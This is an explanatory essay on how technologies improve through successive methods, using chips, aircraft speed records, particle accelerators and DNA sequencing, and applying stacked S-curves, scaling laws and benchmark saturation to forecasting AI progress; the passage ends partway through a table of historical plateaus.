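# When a research approach stops paying off: how technologies change methods, and what that means for forecasting AI

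## What does it mean for a research approach to run out?

A technology usually improves by one method at a time, and any one method eventually stops yielding gains. By the mid-1940s the fastest piston-engined fighters flew at a little over 700 km/h, and engineers had few ways left to speed them up. The power an aircraft needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so doubling an engine's power raised speed by about 26 per cent at best. Near the speed of sound the gain was smaller, because drag rises steeply and the propeller tips, which move faster than the aircraft and so approach that speed first, lose efficiency. Aircraft kept getting faster with the jet engine, which needs no propeller, and by the end of 1945 a jet held the world speed record.

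Aviation also provides an example of the wider trend slowing. Passenger aircraft sped up quickly from 1930 to 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots (some 930 km/h). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from over 100 experts, uses that history as an analogy for a future in which AI progress stalls. When the leading method in any technology slows, including in AI, forecasters have to judge whether the wider trend will slow too. A forecaster who always expected it to slow would have failed to predict the gains from jet engines, while one who never did would have expected today's airliners to be several times faster than they are.

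A *method* is one way of achieving a function, such as powering flight with piston engines. A *paradigm* is the dominant method in a field together with the research programme, tools and standards built around it. The piston-engine paradigm included the engine, the fuels, the test benches and the training of mechanics. A *performance measure* is the quantity people use to judge progress, such as airspeed, transistors per chip or the score on an AI test. *Diminishing returns* means that each further unit of money, effort or computing power produces a smaller gain than the one before. A *plateau* is a period in which the performance measure improves little or not at all.

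A *bottleneck* is the constraint that currently limits progress most. When engineers remove one, another takes its place. For example, once they have got rid of the propeller, the bottleneck may become the shape of the wing or the heat that turbine blades can withstand.

People often confuse diminishing returns with a plateau. A measure can climb steadily despite severe diminishing returns if spending grows fast enough to compensate, and it can level off while plenty of cheap gains remain if everyone stops trying.

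### The S-curve, and what several of them add up to

The usual picture of a maturing method is the S-curve, or sigmoid: slow growth, then fast growth, then a flattening towards a ceiling. The standard formula for it is the logistic function:

y(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t₀)))

Here y is performance at time t, and L is the ceiling. At the midpoint t₀, performance is half the ceiling and growing fastest. The steepness k determines how long the rise takes. Performance climbs from 10 to 90 per cent of the ceiling in about 4.4/k years, which is 11 years if k is 0.4.

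Long before the midpoint, the exponential term in the logistic function's denominator is much larger than the 1, so the curve is almost exactly an exponential with growth rate k. Early data from an S-curve therefore give very little information about its ceiling. Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues (2022) point out in *Beyond S-curves* that good fits are possible only when most of the development is over.

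One logistic curve describes one method. For a technology that changes methods, *Bi-logistic growth* (Meyer, 1994) adds two logistic curves, whose phases of growth may overlap or follow one another. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) extends the sum to any number of curves, each with its own ceiling, midpoint and speed, and fits it to the history of AI. Its main data series count well-known AI systems and research papers, so they measure activity more than performance. A long trend made of successive S-curves is called *stacked S-curves*.

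The table below adds up three hypothetical methods, all with k = 0.4. Method A has a ceiling of 10 and a midpoint in year 10. Method B has a ceiling of 100 and a midpoint in year 20. Method C has a ceiling of 1,000 and a midpoint in either year 30 ("on time") or year 50 ("late"). The figures are rounded, so a row's total may look off by one.

| Year | A | B | C on time | Total, C on time | C late | Total, C late |
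|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 15 | 9 | 12 | 2 | 23 | 0 | 21 |
| 20 | 10 | 50 | 18 | 78 | 0 | 60 |
| 25 | 10 | 88 | 119 | 217 | 0 | 98 |
| 30 | 10 | 98 | 500 | 608 | 0 | 109 |
| 35 | 10 | 100 | 881 | 991 | 2 | 112 |
| 40 | 10 | 100 | 982 | 1,092 | 18 | 128 |
| 45 | 10 | 100 | 998 | 1,108 | 119 | 229 |
| 50 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,110 | 500 | 610 |

With C on time, the total roughly triples every five years from year 10 to year 30. That is close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart, although A is practically finished by year 20 and B by year 30. With C late, the total rises only from 98 to 128 between years 25 and 40, then grows almost fivefold in the next ten years.

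Column B is identical in both worlds. A forecaster in year 25 who studied only method B could correctly conclude that it had used up 88 per cent of its potential, and still not know whether the next fifteen years would bring a fivefold rise or a rise of 30 per cent. The worlds differ only in C, which is already the largest contributor in one and too small to notice in the other.

The exponential trend in the table comes from assuming that each method's ceiling is ten times the last. If each new method added the same amount as the one before, the total would climb roughly in a straight line. Adding the curves together is also a simplification for many measures, since a jet does not add its speed to that of a propeller plane. Using the best method at each date instead of the sum makes the trend lumpier but keeps its general shape. Even in the on-time world, the total goes flat after year 35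 because no fourth method arrives.

### Where these ideas come from

The economic literature on how methods mature took its present form in the early 1980s. Devendra Sahal wrote of "technological guideposts" in *Patterns of Technological Innovation* (1981). TheoryHub's *technological guidepost* entry defines the term as a basic design that "acts as a sign charting the course of future innovation activity". AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) explains that a few essentials of the design stay fixed while engineers add many small improvements. Progress stops when they reach the best possible version of that design, and restarts when somebody introduces a new one. On this account, a plateau in one design is not direct evidence of what another design could do.

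In *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, Dosi (1982) compared technology with science, where researchers rely on a paradigm to judge which problems are worth solving and roughly what a solution looks like. Ordinary improvement follows a "trajectory" set by the paradigm, and a break comes with a new paradigm. This is a problem for forecasters because each paradigm has its own standard of progress. Early jet engines burned so much fuel that they looked poor by the standards of a good piston engine, and someone who tracked only fuel economy would not have seen a successor coming.

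Managers learned of the S-curve mainly through Richard Foster's *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986). Foster argued that early investment in a new technology brings few visible improvements, that research then becomes much more productive, and that its productivity tapers off as the technology nears its physical or architectural limits. A lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare summarizes the pattern as a repeating cycle of learning followed by diminishing returns, and describes its use in forecasting as a comparison of effort with results.

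A method's performance can look different plotted against time than against effort, because the curve over time can flatten simply because people stopped funding the method. This presumably explains some of the levelling-off of piston aircraft after 1945, since the money and the best engineers had moved to jets.

### Limits, costs and saturated tests

"Progress has stopped" can describe different situations. One is that the method has hit a physical limit. AI Impacts gives as examples a transistor the size of a single atom and the Carnot efficiency, the largest share of heat that any engine can turn into work. For an engine running between absolute temperatures T(hot) and T(cold), that share is 1 − T(cold)/T(hot), so an engine using steam at 850 kelvin in surroundings at 300 kelvin can convert at most about 65 per cent, however much anyone spends on it. This limit applies only to heat engines,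 and other ways of making electricity, such as solar panels, can have different limits.

Perhaps more commonly, the method could go further but nobody thinks the progress is worth paying for. AI Impacts suggests that falling fuel prices could have weakened the incentive to improve the fuel economy of farm tractors. Regulation, or a war that pulls researchers onto other work, can have a similar effect. In AI, Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of a leading training run at about $500 million at the start of 2026 and expected $1–10 billion for the next generation. They warn that companies may cut back sharply if revenue does not follow. Unlike a physical limit, this kind of obstacle can go away if chips get cheaper or customers pay more.

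A technology may also still be improving when the measure of its progress has reached its maximum. If every leading AI system scores 97 or 98 per cent on a test, the next system cannot show much progress on it. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare language models, and found that 29 were saturated. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest the test allows in practice. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to that limit, they call it stagnation, which a later change of architecture or training may end.

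The distinction is sound, but Akhtar and colleagues' index does not fully capture it. The index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the statistical noise expected in that gap. Values near 1 mean the top models are bunched together. On a 400-question test where the best model scores 95 per cent and the fifth-best 93, the index is about 0.93, which falls in their "very high" band. If the scores are instead 45 and 43 per cent, the index rises to 0.98, although every model fails more than half the questions. Akhtar and colleagues say that high values can occur at low scores and then reflect the limits of current models, so a reader has to look at the scores as well.

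The count of 29 also depends on how the index handles noise. To stop very large tests from dominating, the index treats a test of 400 questions as if it had only 20 (the square root). If it counted all 400, the 95-against-93 example would drop from 0.93 to about 0.24, in the "low" band. In the paper's own check, that change kept the ranking of benchmarks largely intact (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18 per cent of them stayed in the same band. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation is therefore more reliable than the count of saturated ones.

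### The same terms in AI

A *language model* is a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units, that learns to predict text and can then write it. It first learns from a very large collection of text, in a stage called *pretraining*. According to Bengio and colleagues, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

Later stages refine the result. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model tries tasks, and the training process adjusts it according to how well it scores. The score may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. *Inference compute* is the computing power a trained model uses to answer, including any reasoning it writes out first. Ord (2025) notes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that developers can use it to serve customers or, inside the laboratory,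 as part of a more complex training programme.

A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to the computing power, data or size used in training. In its simplest form, the reducible part of the error is a × C^(−b), where C is training compute and a and b are fitted constants. If b were 0.05, for example, ten times the compute would cut the reducible error by 11 per cent, and halving it would take about a million times the compute. The formula therefore implies diminishing returns from the start, and they do not by themselves show that a method is failing. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) observes that AI progress has continued despite the diminishing returns these laws describe.

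*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, calls them empirical regularities measured over a controlled family of experiments. Unlike Carnot's law, they are not guaranteed to hold at ten times the scale, and they don't describe methods outside that family.

For reinforcement learning, the shape of the curve is less settled. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a line on which each tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same amount to the model's score, while earlier work by Khatri and colleagues (2025) fits a sigmoid with a ceiling. The two can agree over the range measured so far, because the middle of a sigmoid is nearly straight. They diverge at higher levels of compute, the range forecasters most want to predict.

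Pretraining, reinforcement learning and extra inference compute count here as separate methods, but they belong to one paradigm because they use the same networks and chips. They are less independent than methods A, B and C in the table. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* finds that properties of the pretrained model predict how much it gains from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. Jet engines did not depend on better piston engines, but reinforcement learning on a language model starts from the pretrained model, so a slowdown in pretraining could also slow progress in reinforcement learning.

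## How did other technologies keep improving by changing methods?

### Computer chips

People judge progress in chips by how many transistors (microscopic electrical switches) fit on a chip and by how fast they switch. *Moore's law* concerns only the number. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that the number was doubling about every year, and in 1975 he changed his forecast to every two years. For three decades chips also got faster at about the same pace, so few people outside the industry had reason to distinguish the two measures.

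They rose together because of *Dennard scaling*. In 1974 Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, and his colleagues worked out what happens when engineers shrink all the dimensions of a transistor, and its voltage V, by the same factor κ. Its capacitance C, the charge it takes to raise the voltage by one volt, falls to 1/κ of the old value. The transistor switches κ times faster, so the clock frequency f, the number of steps the chip takes per second, can rise by κ. The power one transistor uses is proportional to C × V² × f, which changes by a factor of

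(1/κ) × (1/κ²) × κ = 1/κ²

Since κ² times as many transistors fit into the same area, the heat per square millimetre stays the same. With a κ of 1.4, typical for one generation of chips, the number of transistors doubles and each becomes 40 per cent faster without the chip getting hotter.

Chipmakers never followed the scaling recipe exactly. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues report in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005) that chipmakers kept the supply voltage at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, while features shrank to a quarter of their size. This was possible because they had just changed methods. Most chips of the late 1970s used nMOS circuits, which draw current continuously. CMOS circuits draw it mainly when they switch, and a CMOS processor used roughly a tenth of the power. Engineers had known about CMOS since 1963, but the industry moved to it only in the 1980s,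 when nMOS chips were heading past 10 watts. Designers then used much of the power they had saved to make chips faster. They doubled the clock frequency with each generation, more than the transistors alone allowed, by splitting the work into shorter steps. Power per unit area rose about thirtyfold in some twenty years.

Leakage finally stopped them. A transistor passes a little current even when it is off, and the amount depends exponentially on its threshold voltage, the voltage at which it turns on. The scale of that exponential is kT/q (Boltzmann's constant times temperature, divided by the charge of an electron), which is about 26 millivolts at room temperature and does not shrink with the transistor. *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006) equates a tenfold change in leakage with about 100 millivolts of threshold voltage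 in a hot chip, so lowering the threshold from 400 to 200 millivolts would multiply the leakage by about a hundred. At the 90-nanometre generation, with supplies of 1 to 1.2 volts, leakage had become a significant part of total power, and lowering the supply and threshold voltages further would have made a chip use more power for the same performance. The insulation under the transistor's gate, the electrode that switches it, was also too thin to shrink. *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (The Shape of Code, 2026) puts the limit at about seven atoms, below which significant current leaks through.

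Engineers had seen this coming. Dennard's own 1974 paper noted that not all the voltages could scale, as Horowitz and colleagues point out. A forum comment, *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, finds a fuller explanation in a 1995 paper by Davari, Dennard and Shahidi that gave guidelines for the years up to 2004. Three decades of warning did not save clock speed, as these three well-known processors illustrate:

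| Processor | Year | Transistors | Transistors per mm² | Clock frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 4004 | 1971 | 2,300 | about 190 | 0.00074 GHz |
| Intel Pentium 4 (Prescott) | 2004 | 125 million | about 1.1 million | 3.8 GHz |
| Apple M1 | 2020 | 16 billion | about 130 million | 3.2 GHz |

Transistor density doubled every 2.6 years between the first two chips and every 2.3 years between the last two. Clock frequency doubled every 2.7 years until 2004, but the M1 runs at a lower frequency than the Pentium. Even Intel's fastest desktop chip of 2024, which reaches 6.2 GHz in short bursts, implies a doubling time of about 28 years since 2004. The M1 comes from a line of phone chips, which pack transistors more tightly than desktop chips do, so the comparison probably overstates recent density growth somewhat. The effect is small relative to the roughly 120-fold increase in density between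 the last two chips.

Chipmakers could not raise clock speeds, so they put several processors, or cores, on one chip. Suppose two cores run at half the original frequency, which lets designers cut the voltage by 30 per cent. Each core then uses 0.5 × 0.7² ≈ 0.25 of the original power, so the pair does the same work with half the power. Dennard and colleagues projected that after two more generations, a chip could hold four times as many processors, each about 32 per cent faster, without using more power in total. Computers with several processors had existed since the early 1960s. IBM put two cores on one chip in 2001, and Intel and AMD brought the design to personal computers in 2005.

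Extra cores cannot fully replace a faster clock, because they speed up only the work that a program can divide among them. If 90 per cent of a program can run in parallel, 16 cores make it 1/(0.1 + 0.9/16) = 6.4 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than 10 times as fast. Much of the work of adapting fell to programmers, who had to rewrite software that had previously run faster on each new computer.

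To keep density on its trend, manufacturers had to change the transistor itself. In 2006 Dennard and colleagues wrote that thinning the gate insulation had come to an end unless a "high-κ" material succeeded, one that has the same electrical effect in a thicker layer. (This κ is a property of the material, unrelated to the scaling factor.) Intel started selling chips with a hafnium-based insulator the next year. It then changed the transistor's shape. In a flat transistor, the gate sits above the channel that the current flows through. In a fin-shaped one, the gate wraps around three sides of the channel and shuts the current off more completely. Researchers at Hitachi built a fin-like transistor in 1989, and Intel sold the first processors with fins in 2012. Gates that surround the channel on all sides date from laboratory work in the late 1980s, and Samsung began manufacturing them in 2022.

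Chipmakers also needed light with a shorter wavelength to print finer patterns. The smallest half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) that a machine can print in a single exposure is about 0.25 × λ/NA, where λ is the wavelength and NA measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers. The limit is about 36 nanometres for the older machines, which have a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an NA of 1.35, and about 10 nanometres for extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which have a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an NA of 0.33. Hiroo Kinoshita projected the first EUV images in Japan in the mid-1980s, but chipmakers used EUV in volume only from about 2019. In the meantime, they printed each layer in several passes with 193-nanometre light. *The pace of progress 4 years later*, which revisits a late-2021 forecast about chips, describes the industry as repeatedly postponing the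 hard step because easier alternatives worked well enough.

According to the same review, progress has been mixed in recent years. In 2023 TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, introduced a 3-nanometre process (process names no longer correspond to any real dimension). Its densest chips were only about 35 per cent denser than the M1's generation, whereas three years at the 2004 to 2020 pace would have brought an increase of about 150 per cent. TSMC's 2-nanometre process, which was already in volume production, raises the density of on-chip memory (SRAM) by just under 20 per cent, which the review calls a major bottleneck. Ordinary computer memory (DRAM) doubles in density about once a decade. The industry's roadmap has postponed a half-pitch of 8 nanometres from 2028 to 2033, partly because moving the power wiring to the back of the chip and combining several chips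 in one package have made smaller features less urgent.

Chip clock speeds stopped rising rapidly about twenty years ago. Transistor density kept growing at its old pace until about 2020, though this took an ever larger research effort, and has grown more slowly since. On AI work, chips have improved so much that the review could not isolate what smaller transistors had contributed. Designers now devote large areas of the chip to grids of multipliers and use less precise numbers. A forecast in 2004 that computers would stall, or that they would keep improving, would have been right by some of these measures and wrong by others.

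### Aircraft speed

Aviation had one clear measure of progress, the official speed record, and one clear change of method. The record rose from 275 km/h in February 1920 to 755 km/h in April 1939, when Fritz Wendel set it in a Messerschmitt Me 209, so it doubled about every 13 years. Piston aircraft then almost stopped getting faster. Wendel's piston-engine record lasted until 1969, and by 2017 the fastest straight-line speed for a piston aircraft was 855 km/h, a gain of 13 per cent in 78 years, though few people were paying for faster piston engines by then.

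The propeller tips of wartime fighters were already close to the speed of sound. A tip's speed through the air is √(v² + (πDn)²), where v is the aircraft's speed, D the propeller's diameter and n its revolutions per second. A wartime fighter's propeller was roughly 3.2 metres across and turned about 1,430 times a minute. At 700 km/h, the tips of such a propeller move at about 310 metres per second, while the speed of sound at an altitude of 6,000 metres is 316. Above the speed of sound, more and more of the engine's power goes into shock waves around the blades. Slowing the propeller down helps only a little, because much of the tip speed comes from the aircraft's own speed.

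Work on the jet engine, the successor, was well under way before the limit became pressing. Frank Whittle, a British air force officer, filed a patent in January 1930 for a turbojet, which compresses air, burns fuel in it and pushes the aircraft with the exhaust. Hans von Ohain independently developed a jet engine in Germany. His engine powered the first jet flight in August 1939, four months after Wendel's record, but the aircraft was slower than the Me 209. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) describes poor first versions as the norm and gives other examples, such as the first steam-powered ship to cross the Atlantic, which was slower than a fast sailing ship.

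The next official record came in November 1945, six and a half years after Wendel's, when a Gloster Meteor jet flew at 976 km/h. Wartime secrecy explains most of that gap. A German rocket aircraft had already flown much faster than Wendel within two and a half years of his record, reaching 1,004 km/h in October 1941.

Jets did not speed up progress at first. From 1945 to October 1953 the air speed record rose only from 976 to 1,215 km/h, a doubling time of about 25 years, slower than in the piston era. The main obstacle was drag near the speed of sound, which designers overcame with thin swept wings, reshaped fuselages and afterburners (which burn extra fuel in the exhaust). Until the mid-1950s, the rules also kept record attempts close to the ground, where thicker air limited speed. After October 1953 the record rose from 1,215 to 3,332 km/h in under twelve years, doubling about every 8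 years.

In July 1976 Eldon Joersz flew a Lockheed SR-71 "Blackbird" at 3,530 km/h, and no crewed jet has officially flown faster. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander argues against assuming that a trend is about to flatten. He describes the airspeed record as three or four generations of technology, the last of them ramjets, which he says reached their limit at about 3,500 km/h. A ramjet has no rotating compressor and uses the aircraft's speed to compress the incoming air.

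The record aircraft had turbojets, not ramjets. *Eldon W. Joersz (USA)*, the flight's entry in the files of the FAI, which certifies aviation records internationally, puts it in the "turbo-jet" group and gives the engine as the J58. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Pratt & Whitney J58 Turbojet* also classes the engine as a turbojet. The SR-71 Blackbird's *J58 The Powerplant for the Blackbirds* (2017) mentions that some writers call it a turboramjet, and the design gives them some reason to. Above about Mach 2, twice the speed of sound, six tubes carried part of the air from the middle of the compressor straight to the afterburner. Above Mach 3, the shaped inlet in front of the engine accounted for 54 per cent of the thrust and the engine itself for less than 18. But all the engine's air still went through the first stages of a compressor. An earlier record holder, the French Nord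 Griffon of 1959, did combine a turbojet with a ramjet, and its record of 2,320 km/h stood for less than a month.

Without the ramjet, the official record contains a single change of engine type, from piston to jet, followed by a long and uneven period of refinement. This makes it weaker evidence than Alexander suggests for the claim that new methods keep turning up. The last big gain also came before 1976. The YF-12A, a close relative of the SR-71 with the same J58 engines, set a record of 3,332 km/h in 1965, and the next eleven years added only 6 per cent.

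Heat limits turbojets to speeds close to 3,500 km/h. When an aircraft flies at 3,530 km/h, the air it brings to a halt warms to roughly 420 °C before it reaches the compressor, so the engine can't heat it much further without ruining the turbine. Ramjets have no turbine, so they can go faster. In 2004 NASA's uncrewed X-43A reached 10,870 km/h with a scramjet, a ramjet in which the air stays supersonic throughout.

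Alexander's claim that nobody went further because of a lack of economic or regulatory will is better supported. Rocket power had already proved faster nine years before Joersz's flight, when the pilot William Knight reached 7,274 km/h in the X-15 in 1967. Knight's flight did not count for the same record because a bomber carried the X-15 into the air. By the time of Joersz's flight, reconnaissance satellites were doing much of the SR-71's job, and airlines had little use for such speeds.

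### Particle accelerators

Of these technologies, particle accelerators changed methods most often. Physicists measure accelerators by the energy they give to a particle, in electronvolts (eV). One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains from crossing one volt. In 1954 M. Stanley Livingston, who had built early cyclotrons with Ernest Lawrence, plotted the energy of the leading machines against the year. Each type of machine levelled off, but the highest energy reached by any type rose in a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale. Physicists have updated the *Livingston chart* ever since, and it is a standard picture of stacked S-curves.

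The earliest particle accelerators used one large voltage. John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton split lithium nuclei in 1932 with protons of less than 1 million electronvolts (MeV), but beyond several million volts the insulation breaks down. A cyclotron avoids this problem by using a magnet to bend particles into a spiral and giving them a small push every half-turn. This works only if every turn takes the same time. A particle completes qB/(2πγm) turns per second, where q and m are its charge and mass, B is the magnetic field, and γ is a factor from relativity that rises with energy. At 20 MeV a proton's γ is about 1.02, so each turn takes 2 per cent longer than at the start and the proton soon falls out of step with the pushes.

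Vladimir Veksler in 1944 and Edwin McMillan in 1945 independently found the solution, which was to vary the frequency during acceleration. They showed that particles arriving slightly early or late would drift back into step. A Berkeley cyclotron converted to this method reached 190 MeV in 1946. The synchrotron used the same principle in a ring of fixed size, which needs magnets only along the ring. Brookhaven's Cosmotron, a synchrotron, passed 1 billion electronvolts (GeV) in 1952.

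The cost of iron then limited synchrotrons. The beam strayed so far from its path that the magnets had to enclose a wide channel, and the 10 GeV machine at Dubna in the Soviet Union (1957) needed about 36,000 tonnes of magnets. In 1952 Ernest Courant, Livingston and Hartland Snyder worked out how to hold the beam in a narrow pipe with magnets that alternately squeeze it horizontally and vertically. Nicholas Christofilos, a Greek engineer, had come up with the same idea two years earlier, but physicists had overlooked it. With this method, Brookhaven's next synchrotron reached 33 GeV in 1960 using about 4,000 tonnes of magnets.

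After that, the largest gain came from replacing the stationary target with a second beam. When a proton of energy E hits a stationary proton, most of the energy goes into moving the debris forward, and only about √(2Emc²) is available to make new particles, where mc² is 0.94 GeV for a proton. A 400 GeV beam yields about 27 GeV. When two beams collide head-on, all their energy is available. Rolf Widerøe patented this idea in 1943, and a small Italian machine first stored beams for it in 1961. CERN's first proton collider, in 1971, had beams of only 31 GeV, but matching it with a stationary target would require a beam of about 2,000 GeV.

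Livingston charts usually include colliders at that equivalent energy. On this scale, the energy of the leading machines rose tenfold about every six years from 1932 to 1959, and again from 1959 to 1987, when the Tevatron near Chicago was colliding beams at 1,800 GeV. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN has run at 13,600 GeV since 2022, so a tenfold gain has taken about 20 years since 1987. Equivalent energy rises with the square of the collision energy, which makes gains among colliders look larger. In plain collision energy, a tenfold gain took about 12 years between 1959 and 1987 and has taken about 40 since, so the slowdown is equally severe on both measures.

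The energy of a proton in a circular accelerator, in GeV, is about 0.3 × B × r, where B is the magnetic field in teslas and r is the radius of the bends in metres. Superconducting magnets, which the Tevatron introduced in the 1980s, raised the practical field from about 2 teslas to more than 4, and the magnets in the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) reach 8.3 teslas. Most of the remaining gain in energy has to come from a larger ring. The LHC's tunnel is 27 kilometres long. In 1993, Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, an 87-kilometre American ring, after the government had spent about $2 billion on it. Its collisions would have had three times the energy of the LHC's current collisions. CERN is considering a 91-kilometre tunnel, but protons would not collide in it until the 2070s.

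In 1979 Toshiki Tajima and John Dawson proposed a possible successor to conventional accelerators, which would accelerate electrons on waves in a plasma, a gas of charged particles. In 2019 a team at Berkeley used this method to take electrons to 7.8 GeV in 20 centimetres. A conventional machine gives them a thousandth of that energy or less over the same distance. Nobody has yet built a collider this way, which would require chaining many stages and keeping the beam dense and uniform throughout. Unlike clock speed, accelerator energy has no hard physical limit in sight, but the next step up with conventional methods would cost tens of billions of dollars, and the plasma method is still immature after more than forty years.

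### DNA sequencing

DNA sequencing changed methods while the old method was still improving quickly. The usual measure of progress is the cost of reading a human genome, which is about 3 billion chemical letters long. In 1977 Frederick Sanger published the method that dominated the field for three decades. It copies a stretch of DNA many times, with a few altered letters mixed in that stop the copying wherever they are added. This produces fragments ending at every possible stopping point. Sorting the fragments by length and identifying the last letter of each gives the sequence. From the late 1980s machines did this with fluorescent dyes, and by about 2000 the best of them sorted fragments in 96 fine glass tubes at once.

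The US National Human Genome Research Institute tracked costs at the large sequencing centres it financed. Sequencing a genome there cost about $95 million in September 2001 and about $7 million in October 2007. The cost halved roughly every 20 months, a pace comparable to that of computer chips, and almost all of the gain came from better and larger Sanger operations. Sanger sequencing was limited because each tube handled one piece of DNA at a time, so reading more pieces meant buying more tubes.

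Massively parallel sequencing does not use tubes. In the version that became dominant, a technician attaches millions of short DNA fragments to a glass surface, where a chemical reaction copies each into a small cluster. The machine adds fluorescent letters that stop the copying after a single step. It photographs the whole surface to identify which letter each cluster took up, removes the block and repeats. So each photograph records one letter from each of millions of fragments. The first such machines, which the British company Solexa launched in 2006, produced about a billion letters in a run of a few days, while a 96-tube Sanger machine produced about 70,000 in a run of a few hours.

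Solexa's founders, Shankar Balasubramanian and David Klenerman, had the idea at Cambridge in 1997, about ten years before the large centres adopted the method around the start of 2008. A rival company, 454 Life Sciences, began selling a parallel sequencing machine based on different chemistry in 2005. Solexa's method at first read only about 35 letters at a stretch, while Sanger's managed several hundred, and short pieces are harder to fit together. The short pieces became useful so fast largely because the Human Genome Project had already used Sanger sequencing to produce a reference genome to compare them with. The new method therefore built on the old one's results, as reinforcement learning builds on pretrained models.

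Costs then fell from about $7 million in October 2007 to under $8,000 in October 2011, halving about every five months. After that, they fell more slowly than in the Sanger years, halving about every 33 months to reach about $500 by May 2022. Illumina, which had bought Solexa in 2007, faced little competition for much of that period, so the slower fall may reflect its prices as much as the limits of the chemistry. Ultima Genomics, a newer rival, advertised a $100 genome in 2022, but that price was for the company's own supplies and left out costs that the institute counted.

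The institute assumes that centres read each position of the genome 6 times with Sanger's method and 30 times with the short-read machines, to make up for the shorter reads. The cost per letter of raw output therefore fell after 2007 by a factor about five times larger than the cost per genome did. Both measures exclude most of the cost of interpreting the result, which has not fallen nearly as fast.

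### How the rates compare

| Measure | What held the old method back | What came next | Gap in progress | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | Leaky gates, wavelength of light | High-κ insulation, new transistor shapes, EUV | None until about 2020 | Doubled every 2.6 years | Every 2.3 years to 2020, slower since |
| Clock frequency | Leakage and heat | No successor; more cores instead | Since about 2005 | Doubled every 2.7 years | About 28 years |
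| Official airspeed record | Propellers and drag near the speed of sound | Turbojet | 6.5 years, or 2.5 with secret flights | Doubled every 13 years | 25 years to 1953, 8 years to 1965, then almost flat |
| Accelerator energy (fixed-target equivalent) | Voltage, then timing, then the weight of magnets | Cyclotron, synchrotron, strong focusing, colliders | None until the late 1980s | Tenfold every 6 years | Tenfold every 20 years since 1987 |
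| Cost of a human genome | One piece of DNA per tube | Massively parallel sequencing | None | Halved every 20 months | 5 months to 2011, then 33 months |

A change of method can restore the old rate of progress, as it did for transistor density, or raise it, as in sequencing. But the progress may not last. Jet engines took aircraft to more than four times the speed of the best pre-war piston aircraft, then reached limits of their own. Korzekwa finds that progress often speeds up after a major advance, as in telecommunications, where performance doubled every six years before fibre optics and every two years afterwards. He names computer hardware as an obvious counterexample, since its trend stayed smooth through changes of technology, and he thinks there are about even odds that at least one of his patterns is mostly wrong. The faster period lasted 4 years in sequencing and 12 in aviation,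 so a forecaster who expected either rate to continue would soon have been too optimistic.

The successors were rarely a surprise to specialists. Whittle's patent was 15 years old when a jet took the official record, and more than 30 years passed between the first EUV images and volume production of chips with EUV. Some transitions have taken much longer. Engineers needed about a century to get from Thomas Newcomen's 1712 steam engine, which pumped water out of mines, to steamships and locomotives (The Roots of Progress, 2024). But the successor is much easier to identify afterwards than at the time, when it is one candidate among several. *The pace of progress 4 years later* revisits its author's 2021 list of many possible replacements for today's memory chips and finds that most had gone quiet. It concludes that having ten prospective solutions to one problem helps less than it seems to.

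## How often does progress stall instead, and for how long?

Chips, aircraft, particle accelerators and DNA sequencing are well documented partly because new methods kept them improving. Methods that never replaced anything get much less attention. In the 1970s several electronics companies expected magnetic bubble memory, which stores data in tiny movable magnetic regions, to replace disk drives, but most had given up on it by the early 1980s. IBM worked for over a decade on computers with superconducting switches and cancelled the project in 1983. If either had worked, it would now be a standard example of a new method arriving in time. Estimating the odds of a successor only from cases that turned out well is *survivorship bias*, and it makes successors look more reliable than they are.

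The bias is a particular problem for arguments from the whole history of technology. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the inventor Ray Kurzweil used microchips as his template to argue that stacked S-curves keep technological progress as a whole exponential. A chart of such successions omits the successors that never arrived. Before Kurzweil, the historian Henry Adams made a similar extrapolation from the doubling of coal extraction, predicting in 1909 that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

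A base rate needs a sample that includes the failures. The available studies manage this only partly, and they measure different things.

### AI Impacts' survey of plateaus

In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for clues about AI, marked where progress stopped in eleven data series. It found 23 periods of progress, lasting 5 to 78 years and averaging 20, and 18 plateaus, lasting 5 to 53 years and averaging 21.

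| Measure | Years covered | Plateaus (start, length in years) |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel efficiency of farm tractors, average | 1920–1970 | 1940, 30* |
| Pulling force of locomotives, average | 1904–1967 | 1955, 10 |
| Efficiency of steam power plants, average | 1920–1970 | 1933, 5; 1943, 5; 1960, 10* |
| Altitude reached by a person | 1920–2023 | 1935, 16; 1970, 53* |
| Land speed | 1898–1997 | 1909, 12; 1939, 24; 1970, 27 |
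| Height of the tallest structure | 1950–2020 | 1963, 46 |
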